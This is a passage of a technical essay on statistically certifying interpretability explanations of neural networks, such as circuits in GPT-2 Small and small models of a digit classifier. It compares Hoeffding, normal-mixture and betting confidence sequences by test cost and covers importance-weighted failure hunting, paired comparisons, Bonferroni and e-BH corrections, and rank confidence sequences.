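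Explanation methods used relative-entropy bounds well before the current work on circuits. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, explains a single prediction with an if-then rule. The rule's precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction on altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Anchors samples such inputs and uses relative-entropy bounds to decide when it has sampled enough of them to accept the rule's precision. Certifying a fidelity score is the same kind of problem, except that the changes are to the network's internals instead of the input.

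Bentkus-type sequences improve on another step of Hoeffding's argument, which applies Markov's inequality to an exponential function of the sum. Bentkus applied the inequality to the squared amount by which the sum exceeds some level, chose the level that gives the tightest bound, and compared the result with a worst-case sum of two-valued variables. This bounds the tail more tightly but requires an upper limit on the variance and a numerical calculation. Kuchibhotla and Zheng turned the bound into a confidence sequence by estimating the variance and stitching epochs together. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, betting sequences were narrower than this one for all four types of distribution, though each curve averages only five draws.

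### Betting in language-model evaluation

*CELEUS* (2026), by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, uses betting to estimate a language model's error rate on a benchmark. It calls the gambler's capital an e-process, which is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops. The aim is to evaluate as few questions as possible from a fixed pool of N, assuming that correct answers or human judgements are expensive.

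A smaller model first predicts the loss on every question. The evaluator then draws questions one at a time, favouring those where the prediction is likely to be wrong. If q is the probability of drawing the chosen question, each round produces the number

(losses seen so far + predicted losses for the rest) / N + (new loss − its prediction) / (Nq)

The first term fills the gaps with predictions, and the second corrects them. Dividing by q cancels the preference for some questions, so the expected value of the estimate is always the true average over the pool. Good predictions make the estimate less variable, and the result stays valid even when poor predictions slow the process down. Every remaining question keeps at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, which stops the correction from getting extremely large. The hedged capital process turns these estimates,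 rescaled to [0,1], into a confidence sequence.

The method extends its claim to questions in general by adding a fixed-n Hoeffding interval for the difference between the pool and the population. This is valid because the pool size N is fixed in advance. The method splits the error probability of 0.05 equally between the two steps. For an interval of total width 0.05, the Hoeffding part alone requires a pool of about 3,500 questions, unless the error rate is close to 0 or 1.

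Zhou and colleagues tested six pairs of models on three benchmarks and recorded the median number of questions needed for that width.

| Method | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard betting | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| *CELEUS* without predictions, uniform sampling | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| *CELEUS* | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The headline saving of 54–62% compares the last row with the first. Most of that saving already appears in the middle row, which uses neither predictions nor selective sampling. The evaluator sees less than 7% of the pool, so drawing without replacement cannot explain such a gain, and other differences between the two implementations probably matter. Comparing the last row with the middle row isolates the new ideas better and gives a saving of 18–37%.

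In a separate simulation with a nominal error rate of 5%, the *CELEUS* intervals missed the true value at the stopping time in 2.1% of runs, and standard betting intervals missed it in 3.0%. Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same data to group the questions and build the intervals, missed it in 16.1%. The *CELEUS* experiments approximated the intervals by testing candidate means only at points on a grid. A certificate should use the slightly wider construction in *CELEUS* that also covers the values between those points.

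## Planning a certification, and what published ones cost

A researcher has to choose one of these sequences before the first test, since running several and reporting the most favourable would break the guarantee. The best choice depends mainly on the margin, the distance between the true mean and the threshold. Nobody knows the margin in advance, but a rough guess is enough to estimate how many tests each sequence needs. A wrong guess can make the evaluation longer or leave it without a result, but it doesn't make a false certificate more likely.

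### Preparing the run

Suppose a researcher wants to certify that a small model of a digit network has a fidelity of at least 0.90 under swap tests. The researcher first declares the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the score, which together define the target mean. The researcher then sets the threshold at 0.90, the error probability δ at 0.05 and the maximum number of tests at, say, 1,000.

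The guarantee doesn't require a threshold chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, no lower end in the series is above the target mean, so the researcher can claim whatever value the lower end has reached. If the researcher aimed for 0.90 and the lower end reached 0.93, the run has certified 0.93. But without a threshold, the researcher can't estimate how many tests are needed, and readers may suspect that the researcher set the standard to fit the result.

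A small pilot then gives a very rough first estimate of the margin. If 100 pilot tests produce two disagreements, the estimated fidelity is 0.98 and the estimated margin is 0.08. But the exact 95% binomial interval for the disagreement rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so the margin could be anywhere from 0.03 to just under 0.10. The required number of tests is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so it could differ by a factor of about eleven between these extremes.

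The researcher uses the pilot to tune the sequence and then discards the pilot scores, because a tuning parameter must not depend on the scores it is applied to. The error-spending sequence has nothing to tune, so its pilot tests can count as the first tests of the main run if the researcher includes all of them and changes nothing else.

Once the pilot is done, the researcher writes down the sequence and its parameters and starts sampling from the declared distributions. They update the average and the half-width after each test, and stop when the lower end of the interval reaches 0.90 or the budget runs out.

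### How many tests each sequence needs

If the running average equals the true mean, the lower end reaches the threshold when the half-width has shrunk to the margin. Setting the half-width equal to the margin g therefore gives the number of tests n. For two-sided sequences with δ = 0.05, the results are:

error spending: (4.19 + 2 ln n) / (2n) = g²

normal mixture, tuned to the right n: n ≈ 2.30 / g²

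straight line, tuned to the right n: n ≈ 1.84 / g²

The first formula has n on both sides, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. For a margin of 0.09, a starting guess of n = 1,000 in the logarithm gives 1,111 tests. Putting 1,111 back into the logarithm gives 1,124, and the next two rounds settle at 1,126.

| Margin | Error spending | Tuned normal mixture | Tuned straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
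| 0.10 | 889 | 230 | 184 |
| 0.07 | 1,980 | 470 | 376 |
| 0.05 | 4,170 | 921 | 738 |
| 0.03 | 12,800 | 2,560 | 2,050 |
| 0.02 | 31,100 | 5,760 | 4,610 |
| 0.01 | 139,000 | 23,000 | 18,400 |

Error spending needs about four times as many tests as the mixture at a margin of 0.10, and six times as many at 0.01. At the example's estimated margin of 0.08, error spending needs about 1,470 tests, which is over the budget, while the mixture needs 360 and the line needs 288.

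These figures are not safe budgets, because the running average is as likely to be a little below the true mean as above it. The chance of having a certificate by the calculated sample size is therefore only about even. For a chance of about 90%, the half-width has to be smaller than the margin by 1.28 standard errors. For the mixture, this changes the formula to

n ≈ (1.52 + 1.28σ)² / g²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. A swap test with a fidelity of 0.98 has σ = 0.14, which raises the requirement from 360 tests to about 450. The researcher can take σ from the pilot, since an error in it affects only the budget.

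The table also assumes that the researcher tuned the mixture and the line to the correct margin. A line tuned to a margin g₀ when the true margin is g needs

g₀ / (2g − g₀)

times the planned number of tests. If the researcher plans for 0.08 and the true margin is 0.05, the line needs four times the planned 288 tests, or about 1,150. At a true margin of 0.04 or less the formula breaks down, because the half-width of this line never falls below 0.04, and only a lucky run of scores could produce a certificate. A mixture planned for 0.08 needs about 950 tests at a margin of 0.05 and 1,540 at 0.04, in both cases within 10% of what a correctly tuned mixture would need.

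With a pilot as small as the example's, the mixture is clearly the better choice. Tuned to 360 tests, it has a half-width of 0.049 at the end of the 1,000-test budget, so the researcher can expect a certificate if the true fidelity is about 0.95 or higher. A researcher who needs to certify a smaller margin should increase the budget before starting.

### Certified, refuted and undecided

Asiaee's stopping rule for a minimum uses only the lower end of the interval. It returns "Certified" when the lower end reaches the threshold, and "Not certified" when the budget runs out first. "Not certified" can mean that the whole interval lies below the threshold, in which case the data refute the claim at the same confidence level. It can also mean that the interval still contains the threshold, in which case the claim may well be true.

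Both situations occur in Asiaee's digit experiments. One small model had an estimated fidelity of 0.689 after 5,000 tests, with a half-width of 0.046, so its interval ended at 0.735 and ruled out 0.90. Another had an estimated fidelity of 0.929 but no Hoeffding certificate for 0.90 after 10,000 tests. The half-width at that point is 0.034, so an average of 0.929 gives an interval from 0.895 to 0.963, which includes 0.90. The betting sequence certified the same model after 1,813 tests.

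A report should therefore give the final interval as well as the verdict. With a two-sided sequence, the researcher can certify, refute or leave the question open, and the probability of ever making a false claim in either direction is still at most δ.

A researcher who will never need to refute an explanation can use all of δ for the lower end. For the straight line, this reduces the number of tests from 1.84/g² to 1.50/g². Howard and colleagues note that a one-sided normal mixture is nearly identical to a two-sided one with twice the error probability, so the mixture needs about 1.91/g² tests instead of 2.30/g². For error spending, the constant falls from 4.19 to 3.49, which saves only about 4% of the tests at a margin of 0.10. Even the line and the mixture save less than a fifth, and the researcher can no longer say that an explanation has failed.

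With an unlimited budget, most undecided cases would eventually resolve. Howard and colleagues point out that a confidence sequence whose width shrinks to zero typically excludes any given wrong value eventually, with probability one. If the true mean is above the threshold, the lower end will therefore reach the threshold at some point. This applies to error spending and the normal mixture but not to the straight line, whose width stays above a fixed limit.

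### What it cost to certify small models of a digit network

The digit network classifies more than 98% of test images correctly. Asiaee built the small models of it by reducing its second hidden layer in four ways. The first method keeps the units whose activations vary most, and the second keeps random units. The third, called soft interventions in the paper, merges units using learned linear formulas. The fourth, hard pruning, sets units to zero and deletes their outgoing connections.

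When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no model smaller than the original came close to 0.90. The highest score was the 0.689 mentioned above, from the 256 units with the highest variance. No valid method could reliably certify 0.90 for a model whose true fidelity is around 0.69, so these failures were not caused by the conservatism of Hoeffding sequences.

At a swap probability of 0.1, several models were good enough to certify. Each evaluation used δ = 0.05 and up to 10,000 independently drawn tests. The table compares the reported stopping times with those from the error-spending formula, where the margin is the estimated fidelity minus the threshold.

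| Small model | Estimated fidelity | Threshold | Hoeffding, reported | Hoeffding, from the formula | Betting, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 highest-variance units | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1,141 | 1,126 | 64 |
| 256 merged units | 0.984 | 0.90 | 1,219 | 1,315 | 93 |
| 128 merged units | 0.956 | 0.90 | 3,393 | 3,246 | 131 |
| 256 random units | 0.954 | 0.90 | 3,549 | 3,518 | 249 |
| 256 highest-variance units | 0.990 | 0.95 | 6,888 | 6,826 | 252 |
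| 256 merged units | 0.984 | 0.95 | 9,849 | 9,756 | 342 |

The formula is within 8% of every reported Hoeffding time. Error spending is this predictable because its half-width spans many standard errors, so ordinary fluctuations in the average are small compared with the margin.

The number of tests that betting needs is less predictable. The 64 tests in the first row are the minimum for betting at a threshold of 0.90, and a model with a true fidelity of 0.99 has only a 53% chance of completing 64 tests without a disagreement. The number varies much more when the margin is small. A model with the 128 highest-variance units had an estimated fidelity of 0.917 and took 4,725 tests to certify by betting. When Asiaee repeated this evaluation with five random seeds, the median was 1,217 tests and the middle half of the runs ranged from 763 to 3,263. A single stopping time is therefore a poor basis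 for planning a betting evaluation. Certifying the same model with the Hoeffding method and error spending would have taken about 44,000 tests, more than four times the budget.

The hard-pruned models agreed with the original in only about 10% of tests, roughly what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Even the one with 384 units left did this badly, while a model with 384 random units reached 98.8%. The cause therefore seems more likely to be how the method chose or removed units than the size of the models. An evaluation can reject such a model with very few tests, but a confidence sequence doesn't show what went wrong.

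### What it cost to certify circuits in GPT-2 Small

Asiaee's second experiment measures activation-patching recovery, clipped to [0,1], on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The smallest circuit has three heads, which copy the missing name to the output, and the largest has 13. Each evaluation could use at most 2,000 tests.

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
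|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | not certified | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | not certified | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The nine-head cut-off in the Hoeffding column comes from the test budget and doesn't show that circuits need at least nine heads to be reliable. After 2,000 tests, the error-spending half-width is 0.0696, so a circuit needs an average score of at least 0.9696 to certify 0.90. The nine-head circuit barely met this, and the three-head circuit missed it by about 0.006. By the formula, the three-head circuit would have needed about 2,400 tests and the seven-head circuit about 2,900.

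None of the circuits could be certified at 0.95 with Hoeffding, because the lower end of the interval after 2,000 tests would have been 0.930 even if every recovery had been exactly 1. Before running any tests, the researcher can find the highest threshold the evaluation could certify by subtracting the half-width at the end of the budget from 1.

A similar calculation shows when to give up early. Certifying 0.90 by test 2,000 requires the recoveries' total shortfall from 1 to be at most 60.8. The seven-head circuit's shortfall is about 0.041 per test, so it would have exceeded this limit after roughly 1,480 tests, and the remaining 520 could not have changed the result. Stopping then cannot produce a false certificate, because the run ends without issuing one.

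The betting method needed roughly 100 tests for a threshold of 0.90, mostly because the size of its bets is capped. Even if every recovery were exactly 0.972, it would take 87 tests. The similar betting times of the five circuits are therefore only weak evidence that the circuits themselves are similar.

### Where the tenfold to thirtyfold saving comes from

The abstract of Asiaee's published paper states that betting reduced certification time by a factor of 10 to 30, and the tables above support this for the paper's experiments. The Hoeffding time was 13 to 29 times the betting time in the digit results, and 18 or 19 times for the GPT-2 circuits that both methods certified.

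But every Hoeffding run used error spending, which gives the widest Hoeffding sequence, so part of the saving comes from dropping it. A researcher can get that part without betting by switching to a normal mixture.

The next table separates this gain from the one that betting adds by adapting to the variance. The mixture figures are not experimental results; I calculated them from the formula 2.30/g², assuming that the running average equals the reported estimate. The product of the last two columns is the reported saving, apart from rounding.

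| Explanation | Threshold | Tuned mixture, calculated | Saving from error spending to mixture | Saving from mixture to betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 highest-variance units | 0.90 | 284 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 256 merged units | 0.90 | 326 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 128 merged units | 0.90 | 734 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 256 random units | 0.90 | 790 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 256 highest-variance units | 0.95 | 1,440 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
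| 256 merged units | 0.95 | 1,990 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 circuit, 13 heads | 0.90 | 444 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

In these cases, betting needs between a third and a sixth as many tests as a tuned mixture. Switching the Hoeffding sequence to a tuned mixture contributes about as much to the reported reduction as betting does, and it would also have changed some of the verdicts. With the tuned mixture, the three-head and seven-head circuits would have needed about 560 and 660 tests to certify 0.90, within the budget of 2,000. The merged model with 64 units, which was undecided after 10,000 tests, would have needed about 2,700.

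The calculated figures are somewhat uncertain because the real average fluctuates. For the first row, the mixture would certify after about 270 tests if the model had disagreed twice by then, and after about 305 if it had disagreed four times. The spread is larger for models with more disagreements.

Tuning the mixture separately for each row also gives it an advantage that a real evaluator wouldn't have, but the advantage is small. In every digit row, a single mixture tuned to 300 tests needs at most 12% more tests than the table shows. A researcher could have chosen that setting from a rough pilot.

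Betting could have done better too, because its bets were capped. The best bets for a disagreement rate of 0.01 need about 42 tests, and with them the advantage over the mixture in the first row would be closer to a factor of seven than four.

The reported range understates betting's advantage for the GPT-2 circuits at a threshold of 0.95, which have no reported ratio because the Hoeffding runs couldn't finish. By the formulas, the 13-head circuit would have needed about 25,300 tests with error spending and 4,760 with a tuned mixture, or about 70 and 13 times the 357 that betting took. For the other four circuits, the mixture would have needed 14 to 18 times as many tests as betting.

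The saving is larger here because recoveries vary much less than swap-test scores with a similar mean. A 0/1 score with a mean of 0.97 has a standard deviation of 0.17. After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals for recovery had half-widths of about 0.005, which suggests a standard deviation below 0.1. A tuned mixture has a half-width of 0.034 at that point, regardless of the scores. At a threshold of 0.90, the cap on the bets removes most of the advantage of lower variance, but at 0.95 the margins are small enough for that advantage to matter.

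### When a Hoeffding sequence is good enough

The researcher first estimates what a tuned normal mixture would cost by dividing 2.30 by the square of a cautious guess at the margin, adding an allowance for bad luck, and multiplying by the cost per test. If the total is affordable, a Hoeffding sequence is adequate, though a more efficient method would still save money.

If a certification needs too many samples, another method may need fewer, depending on the variance of the scores. For swap tests, the reduction is at most about fivefold at a threshold of 0.90 and tenfold at 0.95. It can be much larger for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, and the pilot's standard deviation gives a first indication of how large. If that standard deviation is well below 0.1, as it seems to be for the GPT-2 recoveries, and the margin is small, there is a strong reason to switch.

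Some certificates also have to be easy for outsiders to check. This is a weak reason to use Hoeffding for swap tests, because a reader can also check a beta mixture from two counts, and the beta mixture certifies good explanations with far fewer tests. Hoeffding's main advantages there are its simplicity and its known width.

Ease of checking matters more for patching recoveries, where every method that exploits their low variance requires the individual scores. A betting sequence also has no closed form, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note, so checking the whole interval means repeating the calculation for many candidate means.

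The digit network is an example of a classifier that takes little compute to run. It has about 670,000 weights, and a swap test needs at most four runs, two images through each of two models, so each test takes fewer than three million multiplications. Even error spending at a margin of 0.01, which needs 139,000 tests, takes fewer than 400 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do within minutes. The researcher might as well use the sequence that is easiest to explain. Betting would reduce the time from minutes to seconds, but the certificate would be harder to check.

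Suppose one patching test on a large language model, with its clean, corrupted and patched runs on long prompts, costs $2, and a pilot suggests a mean recovery of 0.97. The betting figures below assume the circuit behaves like the nine-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, which had the same estimated recovery.

| Threshold | Error spending | Tuned normal mixture | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $3,950 | $940 | $210 |
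| 0.95 | $62,200 | $11,500 | $830 |

At a threshold of 0.90, a tuned mixture costs about $730 more than betting. That may be a reasonable price for a certificate that anyone can check from two numbers, especially if the researcher can't publish the individual scores. Error spending is hard to justify because it costs four times as much as the mixture and its certificate is no easier to check.

At a threshold of 0.95, the mixture costs nearly 14 times as much as betting. If the true mean is 0.96 instead of 0.97, the margin is halved and the mixture costs about $46,000. Betting also becomes more expensive as the margin shrinks, but the seven-head circuit, with an even smaller margin of 0.009, took 1,545 tests, which would cost about $3,100 at this price.

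The same formula also gives the smallest margin that a given budget can certify. With N tests, a tuned mixture can be expected to certify a margin of about 1.52/√N. A budget of $5,000 buys 2,500 tests, which gives a margin of about 0.03. For a circuit with a mean recovery of 0.97, the researcher could certify 0.90 with a Hoeffding sequence and have money left over, but certifying 0.95 would require a larger budget or a sequence that adapts to the variance.

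## Adaptive sampling, paired comparisons and many candidates

So far the researcher has tested one explanation, chosen in advance, on independent draws. Researchers also search for failures, compare two explanations, or scan a whole network for promising parts. Each of these cases requires a correction to the interval formulas, and the correction widens Hoeffding and betting sequences by very different amounts.

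### Hunting for failures

Suppose a small model fails only on swaps that involve one group of units. The declared intervention distribution Π picks such a swap 2% of the time, and half of those swaps make the two models disagree, so the true disagreement rate is 1%. A researcher who suspects this group would like to test it more often, but a plain average of the resulting scores would then not estimate the average score under Π.

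Importance weighting solves this. Asiaee draws each intervention from the mixture

(1 − α)Π + αq

where q is a proposal, any distribution that favours suspected failures, and α is the share of tests devoted to it. The score from intervention I then gets the weight

w(I) = Π(I) / ((1 − α)Π(I) + αq(I))

The denominator is the probability of drawing I, so it cancels in the expected value of wY, leaving the average of Y under Π, which is θ. This is true of every test whatever q is, so the researcher can revise q after each score, provided they choose it before seeing the next score. The inputs must still come independently from D.

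In the example, if q picks only suspect swaps and α is 0.3, the chance of drawing a suspect swap rises to 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.314, and the chance that a test ends in disagreement rises to 0.157, or about one in six. Each disagreement has a weight of 0.02/0.314, or about 0.064, so the weighted disagreement rate is 0.157 × 0.064, which equals the true rate of 0.01 after rounding.

Under the mixture, every intervention has at least 1 − α times its probability under Π, so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). Weighted scores therefore lie between 0 and 1/(1 − α). Dividing them by this limit puts them in [0,1], where any Hoeffding sequence applies, and multiplying back makes the half-width 1/(1 − α) times as large. The number of tests grows with the square of that factor, so it is 2.0 times as large for α = 0.3, 4 times for α = 0.5 and 11 times for α = 0.7. Error spending needs slightly more tests than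 this because its logarithm also grows with n. At a margin of 0.10, it needs about 1,980 tests for α = 0.3 and about 12,800 for α = 0.7, compared with 889 for unweighted scores.

The weighting widens a Hoeffding sequence even when it makes the estimate far more precise. In the example, the variance of a single score falls from 0.0099 to 0.0005 because frequent small contributions replace rare large ones, but the Hoeffding interval becomes 43% wider. A betting sequence can exploit the lower variance.

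### Does the hunt save tests?

Asiaee compared three ways of drawing interventions under betting, using five matched random seeds and α = 0.3. The static proposal favours units with large outgoing weights. The history-based proposal favours units whose swaps have often coincided with disagreements, and updates its estimates after every 100 tests. The two tasks were to certify 0.90 for a model with a fidelity of about 0.92, and to show that a model with a fidelity of about 0.55 falls short of 0.70. The table gives the median number of tests, with the range of the middle half of the runs in brackets.

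| Task | Independent draws | Static proposal | History-based proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify at least 0.90 | 1,217 (763–3,263) | 1,708 (1,501–3,007) | 3,800 (806–4,031) |
| Exclude 0.70 | 88 (86–150) | 201 (151–219) | 118 (101–129) |

Independent draws had the lowest median in both tasks. Asiaee concludes that history-based sampling is useful for finding failures, since it beat the static proposal on all five seeds of the second task and beat independent draws on three. Three wins out of five is no better than chance. Also, a run that ended after 118 tests had updated its proposal only once, so this task hardly tested whether learning from past failures helps.

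Each test in the first task swaps about 13 of 128 units, and the outcome also depends on the two images, so a preference for individual units may do little to predict which tests will fail. Certification is probably slower because the weights' drawbacks then outweigh their small benefit.

That increase in the number of tests is smaller under betting than under Hoeffding. For the model with the 256 highest-variance units, the median number of tests to certify 0.90 rose from 64 with independent draws to 121 at α = 0.3 and 255 at α = 0.7, with three seeds per setting. Most of the increase comes from the cap on the bets. Rescaling the scores at α = 0.7 lowers the disagreement rate that must be ruled out from 0.10 to 0.03, so an agreement multiplies the capital by at most 1.015 instead of 1.05, and even a run with no disagreements needs 202 tests.

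A researcher who mainly wants failures to study can search for them in a separate run and base the certificate on independent draws. The search then requires extra tests but does not widen the interval.

### Comparing two explanations

To find out which of two explanations is better, a researcher can score both on the same inputs and interventions and apply a confidence sequence to the difference, D = Y₁ − Y₂. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so its Hoeffding half-width is twice that of a single score. This is hardly an improvement on two separate intervals, each with half the error probability. After 10,000 tests, error spending gives the difference a half-width of 0.067 with pairing and 0.068 with separate intervals.

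The real benefit of pairing is a lower variance. In swap tests, D is 0 whenever both explanations match the network or both fail. Only the tests on which exactly one of them fails carry any information. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, a method for ranking language models, call the share of such tests the discordance rate, ρ. If the true difference is Δ and a gambler stakes a fraction λ of their capital on the better explanation, the logarithm of the capital grows per test by about

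λΔ − λ²ρ/2

Hoeffding's lemma, applied to a range of 2, gives λΔ − λ²/2. This is the same expression with ρ = 1, as if exactly one of the two explanations failed on every test. With the best λ, growth is Δ²/(2ρ) when the variance is used and Δ²/2 when it is ignored, so ignoring it multiplies the number of tests needed by about 1/ρ.

If two explanations have fidelities of 0.97 and 0.95, a Hoeffding sequence at δ = 0.05 with the best λ needs about 15,000 tests to show that the first is better. If the two fail independently, ρ is 0.077 and betting needs about 1,140 tests. If the better explanation fails only where the other also fails, ρ is 0.02 and betting needs about 220.

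Asiaee reports one such comparison, between the digit models with 256 merged units and 256 random units at a swap probability of 0.5. The estimated difference was −0.033, so the merged model disagreed with the network slightly less often in the sample. The Hoeffding half-width was 0.067, so the interval included zero and left open which model was better. The betting half-width was 0.016, so the whole interval was below zero.

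Error spending is again partly responsible for that failure. It gives a half-width of 0.067 at about 10,000 tests, whereas a normal mixture tuned to that number of tests would have given 0.030. That would have been just enough to separate the two models, but not if the average had been slightly less favourable.

### Choosing the best of many

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Suppose a researcher builds one candidate explanation around each head, runs 1,000 swap tests per candidate and picks the candidate with the highest average. If every candidate has a true fidelity of exactly 0.90, each average has a standard error of 0.0095, and the highest of 144 independent averages is typically about 2.6 standard errors too high, at 0.925. The ordinary 95% interval around it runs from 0.909 to 0.941 and excludes the true value. Because the researcher checked the results only once, the error comes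 entirely from selecting the highest average.

The danger is greater with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a search through 24,576 features for one to explain why GPT-2 Small fails on certain prompts about keys. The top-ranked feature seemed to represent cryptographic keys. But different features came first with four other random seeds, and removing the original feature from the network ruled out the simplest causal explanation.

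The Bonferroni correction gives each of K candidates an error probability of δ/K. By the union bound, all K confidence sequences then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the researcher can choose whichever candidate looks best and its interval is still valid. In the error-spending formula, the correction adds ln K to the logarithm under the square root. After 1,000 tests that logarithm is about 18. With 144 candidates, the correction adds 5.0, which increases the half-width by 13%, from 0.095 to 0.107.

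This small increase is misleading, because the correction has a small effect only where the logarithm was already large. The table gives the number of tests needed to certify a fidelity of 0.90 for a candidate that never disagrees with the network.

| Method | One candidate | Each of 144 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Error spending | 889 | 1,164 |
| Normal mixture, tuned to the right n | 230 | 498 |
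| Constant bet of −1/2 | 62 | 164 |

The correction increases the number of tests needed by 31% for error spending and more than doubles it for the other two methods, which still need far fewer tests than error spending does.

A researcher who only needs to certify the best candidate can avoid the correction by choosing that candidate on one set of tests and certifying it on a fresh set with the full δ. Work on sparse autoencoders often separates selection from evaluation in this way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selects features on 7,063 prompts and evaluates them on another 1,755. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses separate data to train the autoencoder, select features and evaluate them.

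Testing on fresh data removes the selection error but can't correct a poor selection rule. Guo and colleagues give an example, picked after their main analysis, in which a method based on activations alone ranked features for the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Accepting a few false discoveries

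The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one false claim. A researcher who screens thousands of features may instead be content to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those made.

A gambler's capital when the researcher stops is an e-value, meaning that it is at most 1 on average if the candidate has no effect or fails to reach the threshold. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, describe how the e-BH rule uses the e-values of K candidates. The researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kδ), and selects the top k candidates.

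To prove this, suppose the rule selects k candidates. Each false one among them adds 1/k to the share of false claims. Because it was selected, its e-value is at least K/(kδ), so 1/k is at most δ/K times that e-value. The e-value of a false candidate has an expected value of at most 1, so each false candidate adds at most δ/K on average. There are at most K of them, so the expected share of false claims is at most δ. The proof doesn't assume independence, so it still holds when features are tested on the same prompts and have related scores.

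*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop poster by Khera, applies this rule to autoencoder features. It runs a separate betting game for each feature, using paired ablation experiments to test whether the model's behaviour depends on that feature. On sentence completions like the Mary and John example, the method selected 6 of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small at a false discovery rate of 5%. Bonferroni would have required a capital of 1,780 for each feature. With six selected, e-BH requires 297, which takes about a quarter fewer tests to reach if capital grows at a constant percentage rate.

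Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. On synthetic data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs. This is consistent with the guarantee, but ten runs are too few to test it closely.

Khera also reports that model-X knockoffs selected none of the 89 features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes this method for autoencoders. It compares each feature with an artificial copy that has no link to the outcome. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict the outcome, while Khera tests whether removing the feature changes the outcome. The six-to-none result therefore reflects differences in what the methods test as well as in their statistical power.

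Stopping needs more care with e-BH than with a confidence sequence, which stays valid even if the stopping time is chosen in hindsight. The e-BH proof relies on the expected capital when a game stops, and Wang and colleagues point out that information from one game can distort this expectation in another. Suppose the researcher finishes testing feature A on 1,000 prompts and then tests feature B on the same prompts in the same order. If the researcher learns from A's scores that prompt 501 is hard, they can stop B's game at prompt 500, just before a likely loss.

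Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if each new round of scores depends on the past only through the choice of input. Testing all the features on each independently drawn prompt before moving to the next satisfies this condition. The researcher also has to use each game's capital at the time of stopping. The proof doesn't cover the highest capital a game has reached, because its expected value can be above 1.

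### Ranking all the candidates

Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences address the broader question of how the candidates rank. Their candidates are language models that answer the same benchmark questions, but the method requires only that every candidate has a score in [0,1] on every test. It would also apply to competing circuits scored in [0,1] on the same patching tests.

For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first is better than the second. The method considers every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and discards an ordering if the average capital of the gamblers betting against it ever reaches 1/δ. Gamblers who bet against the true ordering are playing games that don't favour them, so the probability of discarding that ordering is at most δ. The method reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. It needs no union bound over pairs,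 because everything it reports is correct as long as the true ordering has not been discarded.

The number of possible orderings grows from 13 for three models to 545,835 for eight, so Khosravi and Huo use a shortcut for longer lists. The shortcut certifies at least every comparison that Bonferroni would, but may miss some that the full method finds.

In simulations with six equally good models and 200 looks at the results, ordinary rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used to build them. The new method was wrong at least once in 1.6% of runs. With a single planned look, the ordinary intervals were wrong in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated looks caused the high error rates.

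Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions. Halfway through the questions, their method had certified 86% of the 77,802 true pairwise differences, compared with 83% for a standard fixed-sample method. A quarter of the way through, it had certified 76%, compared with 77%. Validity at every look therefore sacrificed almost no power here, even though the Bonferroni correction for 395 models requires a capital of over three million. The loss was small because the logarithm of that number is only 15 and most pairs of models are far apart in accuracy.

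Dropping models whose position is already clear reduces the amount of evaluation most. The method needed 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation to determine whether each of the 395 models belongs in the top three, and between 15% and 47% of the full evaluation on five other benchmarks. The same approach would let a researcher stop testing weak circuits early and use the remaining runs on circuits that could still be among the best.

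Like the straight line, the default bets never shrink towards zero, so the method may never separate two candidates whose difference is less than about 1.5% of their discordance rate. The guarantee also requires that the list of candidates be fixed at the start and that tests be chosen without regard to earlier scores, which rules out searching for failures at the same time. A circuit can rank first among the candidates with a fidelity well below 0.90, so certifying the threshold still requires a separate confidence sequence with its own share of δ.

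## What can invalidate a certificate, and what a valid one leaves open

A certificate's error guarantee holds only if the researcher follows the procedure the proof assumes. A reader can find some departures by checking the method, such as a half-width formula with a missing exponent, or scores from one prompt counted as independent tests. To find departures that happen during the run, the reader needs a record of what the researcher did.

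### Breaches during the run

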